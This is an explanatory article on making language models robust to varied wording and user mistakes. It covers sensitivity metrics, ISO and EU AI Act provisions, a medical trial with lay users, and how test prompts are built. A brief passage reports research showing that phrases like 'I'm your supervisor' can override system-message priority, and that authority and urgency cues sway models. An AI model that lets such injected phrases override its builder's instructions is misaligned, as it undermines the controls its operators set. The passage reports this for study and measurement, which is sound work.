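# Designing language models to tolerate varied prompts and user mistakes

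## What it means to design for varied wording and user mistakes

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives. People use these models through chatbots, search tools and office software, mostly by typing requests in ordinary language. Two people who want the same thing rarely word it the same way, and many people type in haste, misspell words or leave out a fact the answer depends on. Models have often answered a request well in one wording and badly in another. People can be taught to write better requests, which is called prompt engineering. Developers can also treat tolerance of varied wording and mistakes as a property to design, train and test for, as they do with speed or security.

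### One request in four forms

Suppose a letting agency runs a chatbot, and a tenant wants to know the total rent for a six-month stay.

| What the tenant types | How it differs | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The rent is 1,200 euros a month. What will I pay in total for six months? | (starting point) | 7,200 euros |
| How much does a six-month stay cost altogether at a monthly rent of 1,200 euros? | Correct rewording | 7,200 euros |
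| teh rent is 1200 euros a mnoth, waht wil i pay in totl for six monhts | Typing errors | 7,200 euros |
| The rent is 1,200 euros a month. What will I pay in total? | Length of stay missing | Ask how long the stay is |

The correct rewording is an *error-free variant* because it asks for the same thing in other words. The typing errors, the missing length of stay, and false statements, such as a rent of 1,200 euros a year, are all *user errors*, meaning mistakes in what the user typed. They need different treatment. When words are misspelled, the model should simply answer, because anyone can work out what they were meant to be. But it can't work out "six months" from a message that never mentions it, so a confident figure there would be a guess. A typo can also make a statement false without leaving a visible error, as when a tenant types 9 instead of 6.

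Research often groups varied wording and user mistakes together. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, call two prompts "intent-aligned" if they serve the same underlying goal despite different wording, a different layout or minor spelling errors. This grouping works when both prompts should get the same answer, but it doesn't cover missing information, as when a tenant leaves out the length of stay. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, distinguishes sensitivity to the wording of equivalent tasks from a broader "specification fragility", which covers underspecified or slightly ambiguous requests.

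*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or scores change when the same request is worded differently. Low sensitivity alone is not enough, because a chatbot that replied "7,000 euros" to every version of the question would have no sensitivity even if that answer were wrong. The index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose measures only sensitivity by design, since it compares a model's responses with one another and not with the correct answer. *Prompt robustness* therefore means low sensitivity together with good answers.

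Averages hide a lot, so two further quantities matter. The *worst-prompt score* is a model's score under the least favourable wording in a test set. *Per-example variance* is how much the result on a single question varies across wordings. For example, a model might answer questions 1 to 80 of a hundred correctly under one wording and questions 21 to 100 correctly under another. It scores 80 percent both times, but forty of the hundred answers change between right and wrong.

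### Who controls which part of the prompt

The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers, and the user writes only some of it. The company that builds the product writes the *application prompt*, which users usually don't see. For the letting agency, this might be a paragraph on the chatbot's job, a price list and a few sample answers. The tenant writes the *user input*. Software then combines the two, often using a *template*, which is fixed wording with slots to fill, such as "Tenant's question: ___". Researchers assemble test prompts similarly. The prompts in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) consist of an instruction, a few solved examples and one new item to solve. The labels, punctuation and spacing around each item follow the same format.

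This division determines which remedy can address which problem. *Prompt optimisation*, an automatic search for an application prompt that scores well, leaves the model's weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged. It can find an instruction that makes the chatbot ask for a missing length of stay, but it cannot change what the tenant types. *Fine-tuning*, further training of an existing model on chosen examples, changes the weights and so can alter the response to any part of the prompt, but it requires access to the weights or to a service that tunes them. Some fine-tuning adds a *consistency objective*, a term in the training loss that penalises different behaviour on equivalent prompts. Either remedy needs to be tested on *held-out wordings*, which the developer keeps out of training and optimisation, because a system may do well only on the phrasings used there.

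People also differ in their ability to test wordings. A *practitioner*, who builds with language models and has test data, tools and time, can try fifty wordings on a few hundred questions and compare the scores. A *lay user*, who has no training in how to prompt, sees one answer to one wording and cannot tell whether another wording would have done better.

Builders who write the application prompt still don't fully control the model's behaviour. Many models accept the builder's instructions in a separate system message, which should take priority over the user's instructions. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, report from earlier work that models often fail to follow this priority, and that a phrase like "I'm your supervisor" in the wrong place can override it.

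### Why wording affects a text predictor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens it has so far it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer *y* therefore depends on the exact prompt *x*, written P(*y* | *x*). If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two versions of the rent question and *y*₁ is the model's answer to *x*₁, then a model that is insensitive to the change should satisfy

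P(*y*₁ | *x*₁) ≈ P(*y*₁ | *x*₂),

which is the condition from which Chatterjee and colleagues derive their index. Nothing in ordinary next-token training imposes it. In human text, style is real evidence about what comes next: an exam question tends to precede a terse answer, and a rambling forum post tends to precede another forum post. A model that predicts text well will use such cues. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from a range of earlier experiments, namely that a prompt specifies a task and also influences which task the model infers.

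Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt's format can be identified from the internal state of one model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They recorded that state just before the model began to answer, using ten formats for each of 31 tasks, and trained a simple classifier to identify the format from it. The classifier was right at least 98 percent of the time on every task. So a change of punctuation that a human reader would hardly notice shifts the model's internal state consistently, even though its effect on the answer is hard to predict.

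In the same work, the researchers took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing only capitals, separators, spacing and option numbering. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats, the figure that made prompt sensitivity well known. In a task of identifying which of four types of stereotype a passage concerns, replacing the colon after the labels "passage" and "answer" with a space raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent, while random guessing would give about 25. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

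Those are extremes. The median spread, over ten random formats per task, was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5 it was 6.4 points over 320 formats, with a maximum of 56. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and several were not chat models, so the result is best read as history. Later sections show how far it still holds and discuss the dispute over whether some of the measured sensitivity comes from how tests score answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* argues that later models no longer need carefully made examples but can still react to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

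### Where the burden can lie

Somebody has to absorb the variation, and there are three candidates: the user, the application builder and the model developer.

The case for the user is that prompting is a skill like any other. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, calls prompt engineering a critical skill for bridging human thinking and the way models operate. It also concedes that writing effective prompts can be hard even for experienced users, which rather weakens the case. The formatting experiments weaken it further. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model correlates only weakly with its performance on another, so a trick learned on one product may not carry over. Nor did small adjustments lead anywhere in particular. When they made two successive single changes to a format, accuracy moved steadily in one direction about a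 third of the time, which is what shuffling the three results at random would give. A person who tinkers with punctuation has no slope to climb. (Adding a missing fact is another matter, and plainly does help.)

Users seem to be getting less explicit about what they want. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) annotated 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to leaving the system to infer it. People who share their conversations may not be typical, but the finding is a reason to doubt any plan that depends on users becoming more explicit over time.

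*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) treats high sensitivity to phrasing as a problem of fairness and accessibility, because models may perform differently for people who write in dialect or in nonstandard ways. People whose phrasing is less typical could then get worse answers.

Builders can take on part of the burden. Sclar and colleagues call picking one format that works well enough a valid choice for someone building a system on top of a model. This fixes the format of the application prompt but leaves user input as varied as before. They left the problem of making models themselves robust to format, during training or afterwards, to future research. The argument for moving the burden off the user seems strong to me for error-free variants, since the user has done nothing wrong. For omissions, the burden can only partly be moved, because only the tenant knows the length of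 the stay, and the most a builder or developer can do is make the system detect the omission and ask.

### Precedents in usability engineering and law

Designers of ordinary software faced this question long before language models. The international standard on interaction principles, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), Part 110, lists "use error robustness" among seven principles. Under this principle, a system should help the user avoid errors, tolerate "identifiable errors", and help the user recover. The letting agency's system could help users avoid errors with a form field for the length of stay, tolerate misspellings by answering anyway, and help users recover by asking them a question. The word "identifiable" matters because a system cannot tolerate an omission it fails to detect.

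The standard defines a use error as an action, or a lack of action, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. ISO prefers "use error" to "user error" to avoid implying that the user is to blame. A note excludes system malfunctions from the definition. A correct rewording that produces a wrong answer looks more like a malfunction than a use error. It fits better under conformity with user expectations, another principle in the same list, under which a system's behaviour should be predictable from the context and common conventions. Varied wording and user mistakes therefore fall under separate principles, although the standard was not written with either problem in mind. ISO confirmed the edition in 2025 and it remains current, but its scope excludes the specifics of artificial intelligence features.

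The European Union's AI Act makes a related idea a legal duty. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks. Typing errors and omissions fit this language fairly well. Divergent answers to a correctly reworded prompt might count as an inconsistency within the system, even though the rewording is not an error, and paragraph 1 separately requires consistent performance. The Article never mentions prompts and sets no threshold. The Act's preamble, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, suggests a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur, which is similar to a model stopping to ask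 the user a question.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The duty generally applies to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It would probably never apply to a letting agency's chatbot.

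The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the amendments, shows no change to the wording of the robustness duty, although the Commission may limit its application to some Annex I products where other law protects people equally well. Under the amended Act, the provider of the high-risk system carries the duty, and a company that supplies the underlying model must generally agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give. Companies must still support their staff's AI literacy, but this requirement is now softer because they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

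### When wording carries meaning

The main objection to designing for varied wording is that people choose their words for a reason. "Could you look at this when you have time" and "I need this now" may refer to the same task, but a good assistant would treat them differently because the second is more urgent. A model trained to ignore differences in wording might also learn to ignore that urgency.

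Geng and colleagues measured how strongly such cues affect models. They gave five open-weight models pairs of contradictory but harmless instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and that it reduces it. With nothing else in the prompt, the models mostly attempted both. The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases before the second instruction, including appeals to authority, urgency and past favours. The phrases systematically shifted the models towards the instruction they accompanied, and the strategies ranked very similarly by strength across all five models. The researchers call this susceptibility "not necessarily a flaw", since people also respond to urgency and authority. It becomes a problem when it overrides intended controls or when nobody has measured it.

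Prompts that researchers choose as equivalent can still differ slightly in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that grade other models' output. One version asks whether a response is "understandable", another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy but decipherable response could fairly earn a yes to the first and a no to the second, and human annotators who compared such pairs rated how similar the tasks were at 76 out of 100. These differences in meaning can explain only part of the inconsistency in the models' grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated, but only 0.40 on average across rewordings. In earlier studies of human annotators that Subasic and colleagues cite, rewording the guidelines lowered agreement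 by only about 0.1.

The objection therefore narrows the goal but doesn't invalidate it. A designer has to decide which features of the answer should stay the same when the prompt changes. If the tenant adds that the landlord is waiting on the phone, the reply should get shorter, but the total should still be 7,200 euros. If the tenant writes "six weeks" instead of "six months", the total has to change, and a test of readiness has to check for that too.

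## What practitioners can do with prompts and what lay users do

The developer of the letting agency's chatbot can test how it handles varied wording before any tenant uses it. The developer first needs labelled cases, which are realistic questions paired with the right responses. Two hundred old emails from tenants would do, if someone at the agency records the correct total for each or notes that the chatbot should ask how long the stay is. The developer then runs several application prompts on all two hundred cases and compares the scores. If rewriting the prompts by hand stops improving the scores, the developer can use prompt optimisation to search for better ones. The cases then serve as a regression test, a fixed set that the developer reruns after every change. After the agency edits its price list or moves to a newer model, the developer can use the results to find questions that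 the chatbot used to handle correctly but now gets wrong.

A tenant asks a chatbot a question once, reads the answer and decides what to do. If the chatbot gets one question in five wrong, the tenant has an 80% chance of getting a correct answer and seeing no sign of a problem. A developer who tries 50 cases should see about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 70,000. The tenant could reword the question and ask again, but if the two answers disagree, that shows only that at least one is wrong, not which. For many questions, the tenant has no easy way to check the answer because they don't know enough to recognise a correct one.

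Some direct evidence suggests that lay users struggle to judge answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the three chatbots, while the laypeople gave all three similar, favourable marks. Among ChatGPT's replies, those the physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The ten laypeople, with an average age of about 25, are a small and narrow sample of the public.

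Checking a chatbot's answers against other sources is also uncommon. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

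### Trial and error without testing

People given a practitioner's tools don't automatically adopt a practitioner's habits. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that guides a user through a recipe. The researchers' design tool let participants edit the prompt, chat with the result and systematically test a changed prompt on earlier conversations.

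The participants made little use of the systematic part. They edited the prompt when they saw a bad reply and moved on once a reply looked right, without checking whether the edit worked in other conversations or broke something that had worked before. They drew broad conclusions from single observations. They also tended to instruct the model as they would a person, and relied on instructions where examples of good replies might have worked better.

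GPT-3 needed more careful prompting than later models, so the tricks that participants missed are now dated. The habit of judging a prompt by one conversation depends less on the model. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, found related difficulties in a larger group of 120 beginning programmers at three institutions, who struggled to write and edit prompts for code.

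### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

The most detailed evidence on lay users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

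The researchers randomly assigned participants to four arms. In three arms, people chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. In the control arm, they could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and data collection continued until every arm had 600 responses. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the conditions answer as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

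When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control arm chose the right level of care about as often as the participants who used models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in all four arms tended to underestimate the urgency of their cases.

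The gap between model and user is therefore about 60 points for identifying conditions but only about 12 for choosing the level of care, and the gap for level of care was not statistically significant for Llama 3. A patient's safety depends more on the level of care, which the models on their own got wrong nearly half the time. Even a user who passed on every fact would often have received bad advice.

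### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for mentions of a relevant condition, so readers can trace the correct answer from the model's knowledge to the user's decision.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentions one while chatting with a participant | Participant names one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
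| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, happened before the model had suggested anything useful. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, and any of these details might have pointed to gallstones.

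Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so it would be unfair to call this carelessness. It is also why doctors interview them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's own account and the orderly case description given to a model in a medical test. It cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. On that evidence, most of the work of diagnosis is getting the facts from the patient, and a test that supplies those facts skips that work.

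The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, the model began with correct suggestions but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it elaborated on one minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", and neglected the rest. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

One pair of conversations shows how hard it can be to separate sensitivity to wording from missing information. Two GPT-4o users with the brain haemorrhage scenario sent very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent responses to similar inputs. However, only the user who got the right advice had mentioned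 that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The other user had left out an important fact, so the messages differed in more than wording. The model's second answer was still wrong, because the three symptoms both users reported were alarming enough to rule out lying down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more, and it came after a relevant condition had appeared on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. Two users seem to have relied on how the model sounded, one of them explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Participants were generally more confident when they were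 right, so they had some sense of their own reliability. But the GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache knows when it began without rereading a scenario, but may be too frightened or ill to type a good description. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results.

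### Benchmarks and simulated patients

Common tests of medical chatbots would have given little warning of these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60 percent. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80 percent on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20 percent, and exam scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' scores.

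The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models before answering the two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the human figures. Their answers were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

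The simulation mostly failed to show which scenarios give people the most trouble. Had it done so, it could have been useful even though it was too optimistic. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise in the simulated score went with a ten-point rise in the human score. For the level of care, the coefficient was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, with wide margins of error. For conditions, it was between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship.

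If the letting agency's developer invents the two hundred test questions, each will probably include the rent and the length of stay, because the developer knows that the answer depends on both. A high score on these questions is weak evidence that the chatbot will work for tenants who leave those details out. Old emails would be a better source of questions, and watching a few dozen tenants use the chatbot would be better still, since it would also show whether they understand the replies.

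### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so by late 2026 all three models were several generations old. They cautioned that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but that it was unclear whether their users would benefit. Repeating the study with newer models would settle this. The trial closest in design is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which is complete and compared an AI chatbot with internet search among 6,360 participants. It ran from April to July 2025, so newer models have since replaced those it tested too.

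Other recent tests use newer systems but leave out the human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians. The product recommended too little urgency in 52 percent of the emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that this test had forced the system to answer with one of four letters and suppressed clarifying questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 17 scenarios in both the exam format and patient-style messages. They attributed the failures to the format.

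If they are right, freer conversation brings out more of a good model's ability. But researchers wrote the messages in both tests, and no patient had to act on the replies. Newer models may well have reduced the first loss seen in the Oxford trial by asking better questions and getting more out of a vague message. The second loss depends on what people do with the reply, so tests without people can't measure it.

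### Teaching people to prompt

One response to the trial is that the public needs lessons. Flashman (2026) makes this case in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, on behalf of the organisation Patient Safety Learning, but concedes that Britain's health service has no obvious mandate to provide them. Two small experiments offer some evidence on whether lessons work.

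Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop. Before and after it, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn a research summary into a post of at most 280 characters. After the workshop, more of them supplied context (20, up from 12) and refined their prompts over several attempts (21, up from 16). They also rated their own expertise higher.

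The posts did not clearly improve. Four experts scored them without knowing which predated the workshop, subtracting points for errors and adding points for depth. For an article about psychiatric hospital care, the mean score rose from −1.31 to −0.69. For one about gun violence, it fell from 0.13 to −0.62. The researchers describe both changes as non-significant in the text, but their table gives a p-value below 0.05 for each. Ratings from 285 ordinary readers barely changed on most measures. The experiment had no untrained comparison group. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 222 participants to detect effects of the size they saw, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit.

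In a randomised experiment from June 2026, some of the 55 engineering students took a 45-minute lesson on describing programming tasks to a language model, while the others did an ordinary exercise in reading code. Test scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the lesson and by 1.1 after the exercise, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant. The students' belief in their own prompting ability rose by 35.4 points after the lesson and by 21.9 after the exercise, which was a statistically significant difference.

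In both experiments, confidence increased more reliably than performance. This does little harm to a practitioner with a regression test, because the test will expose a bad prompt even if its author is confident in it. A lay user has no such check, and extra confidence could make them more likely to believe a wrong answer.

Knowing the subject may help more than knowing how to prompt. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to solve cases with or without a language model. Students with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. These results are only loosely comparable to the Oxford trial's because the cases and scoring differ. Still, medical students have some idea which findings matter and which suggestions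 are implausible, and Bean's participants went wrong on both of those points.

### What records of real conversations add

Chat logs show how people write prompts without training. In the ChatGPT conversations that Šekrst and Karlić annotated, users left the requested action implicit more often in 2025 than in 2023. Journalists write for a living, but they also left things out of their prompts before their workshop. Of their 29 dialogues from that period, 12 supplied context, two asked for step-by-step reasoning and one gave an example of the desired output.

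*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* cites OpenAI's figures for 2025, in which 49 percent of ChatGPT queries sought advice and 40 percent delegated a task such as writing. Users can judge an email they delegated by reading it, but advice is harder to judge that way.

Christopoulos, Mystakidis and colleagues, in *How does collaborative prompting behaviour develop and relate to effectiveness in problem-solving* (2026), logged the prompts of 45 groups of school and university students who used AI tools of their choice to solve a mystery. Groups did better when a higher share of their prompts evaluated or organised information rather than searched for or interpreted it, even after the researchers accounted for the total number of prompts. Prior experience with AI had no reliable association with success, which doesn't suggest that people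 learn the skill just by using the tools. The more successful groups may have written more evaluating and organising prompts because they were better at solving mysteries, so the association doesn't show that changing the prompts would change the result.

Logs don't record what users omit, such as the six months the tenant had in mind but didn't mention in the question. Bean and colleagues could count incomplete messages only because they had written the scenarios and knew what was missing.

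### What better wording could recover

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether beginning programmers' prompts fail because students lack technical vocabulary or because they don't realise how much information the model needs. The researchers tested the first explanation by changing the technical terms in prompts and seeing how this affected the resulting code, and examined the second by tracing students' edits between attempts. Poor vocabulary was associated with failure but did little to cause it. The information in the prompt predicted success, and students often got stuck making trivial edits that added no new information.

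The Oxford trial fits this pattern. Better wording could recover some of the first loss, such as when a closed question narrowed the reply or a marginal detail diverted it. It could not help someone who never mentioned where the pain was, unless the new wording happened to include that fact. Bean and colleagues did not measure how the 26 points divide between these causes, but more than half of the transcripts began with an incomplete message, which suggests that missing facts account for a good part of them.

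The model can also help make up for what a user's prompt leaves out. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations between models and simulated patients. In 30 percent of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. In another 40 percent, it had enough information but still hedged or gave general advice about further tests. Rewording the patient's first message would not reliably fix either failure.

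A better-worded question also couldn't prevent most of the second loss, since the model had already named a relevant condition. Asking which suggestion is most likely and which would be most dangerous to miss might well help, but a user needs some medical sense to think of asking. A developer can write the same request into the application prompt once, along with an instruction to ask about the onset, location and severity of any pain before giving advice. Every user then benefits without having to know about these instructions, and the developer can test on real people whether they work.

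## Building a set of test prompts and measuring the effect of wording

The letting agency's two hundred old emails contain each question only once, in one tenant's words, so a score on them measures only how well the chatbot handles those wordings. To find out whether a tenant who phrased a question differently would get the same answer, the developer needs several wordings of each question, evidence that they ask the same thing, and a scoring method that shows how the results differ between wordings.

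### Collecting the wordings

The developer can reword the application prompt or the user input. Comparing versions of the application prompt shows which to choose and how much the choice matters. Rewording a tenant's question shows how unevenly the chatbot will treat people. Studies usually vary one or the other, and their results are not interchangeable. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put the same questions into 12 templates, whereas Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves.

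Researchers have written different wordings of prompts by hand and generated them with models. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, wrote 12 prompts per task, three in each of four styles: a bare request, one that gives the model a role, one that adds emotional encouragement, and one that specifies the output. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini restructure each question or change its tone, then discarded any candidate that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original, because small changes such as a moved comma test very little. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* describes a third method, translating a prompt through a series of quite different languages and back into English.

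Generated wordings are probably easier for a model than real ones. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm to most models' performance and occasionally improved it. One explanation they offer is that a language model standardises the language as it paraphrases, which makes the question easier. Faghih and colleagues likewise regard their set as a lower bound on the variation real users produce. The developer can correct for this with little effort by describing the situation to a few colleagues (this flat, this rent, six months) and asking each to type the question without seeing the others' versions.

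### Checking that they ask for the same thing

If a rewording changes the question, a correct model will change its answer and the test will count that as a fault. Faghih and colleagues guarded against this with two automatic filters. One asked GPT-4.1-mini whether both versions requested exactly the same information. The other used a smaller model to test whether each version logically followed from the other. Testing both directions helps catch a version that drops a condition, since it may follow from the original but not imply it. People then compared about 1,250 of the pairs that passed both filters and agreed that 92 to 98 percent asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

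If even 5 percent of rewordings drift in meaning and each question has ten, about 40 percent of questions will have at least one bad rewording (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Drift doesn't always change the right answer, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions under a stricter check with several judges. Still, drift can distort any measure that depends on a question's single worst wording.

Romanou and colleagues used a more practical criterion. A change preserves meaning if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8 percent met this criterion. The letting agency's developer can apply the same test by hand, checking whether the correct total for each variant is still 7,200 euros and whether a reader could still work it out.

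*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that gives judges, meaning models that grade text, the same item under two differently worded instructions. An earlier version failed review. One of its templates reversed the question, so a perfectly consistent judge seemed to contradict itself, and measured disagreement rose for every model. An automatic audit of the rebuilt version confirms, among other things, that both wordings allow the same answers and that neither reverses the question. But the researchers acknowledge that no independent person or model has rated whether the forty pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement.

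The set also needs some near-twins in which a changed fact changes the answer, such as the "six weeks" version of the rent question.

### Keeping errors apart and holding wordings out

Messages with user errors belong in a separate set, because the right response to some of them is a question rather than a total, and a single score would mix two kinds of success. A combined score also depends on how much of each kind of message the set contains. On multiple-choice exam questions, Chatterjee and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the chat version of Llama 3 8B at 0.09 for spelling errors, 0.13 for paraphrases and 1.05 for changes of template, on an index explained below. An equal mixture of the three scored 0.65, which doesn't show which kind of variation caused the problem.

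The developer should choose the held-out wordings before anyone starts improving the system. Holding out a whole source, such as everything the colleagues typed, makes a harder and more informative test than hiding three of ten generated rewordings of each question, since those three will resemble the other seven from the same generator. The test should also hold out every wording of some questions, because a system that has already been exposed to one wording of a question has an unfair advantage on the others.

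### Asking twice in the same words

Many models choose each token partly at random, and some hosted models vary even with the randomness turned down. Two wordings can therefore get different answers for reasons unrelated to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by repeating an identical prompt as well as rewording it, then subtracting:

effect of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement across two identical prompts.

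Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8 percent of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 79.2 percent of the time when it was reworded, so rewording reduced its consistency by about 20 percentage points.

Subtracting agreement across wordings from agreement across identical prompts can mislead when the latter is low. In one DeepSeek V4 Flash configuration, agreement on the same task was 62.8 percent across wordings and 63.0 percent across identical prompts. The difference is almost zero, but the judge's verdicts differ on more than a third of items even when the prompt stays the same, which leaves little consistency for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about a judge on a task where its agreement across identical prompts is below 90 percent. They chose that threshold after a pilot study, and they report that their pooled conclusions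 hold without it.

### Measures of score and measures of stability

Suppose there are *n* questions and *m* wordings. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers question *i* correctly under wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of wording *j*, written *a*ⱼ, is the average of *y*ᵢⱼ over all questions, and *ā* is the average of *a*ⱼ over all wordings. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of wordings under which the model answers question *i* correctly.

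| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across wordings | √[(1/*m*) Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − *ā*)²] | How far a typical wording's score lies from the mean |
| Best-to-worst gap | maxⱼ *a*ⱼ − minⱼ *a*ⱼ | The most that a choice of wording can cost |
| Worst-prompt score | minⱼ *a*ⱼ | Accuracy under the least favourable wording |
| Answer agreement | (1/*n*) × number of questions with the same answer under wordings *j* and *k* | How often two wordings lead to the same answer |
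| Per-example variance | *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), then averaged over questions | How much single questions switch between right and wrong |
| All-correct score | (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ | Share of questions right under every wording |

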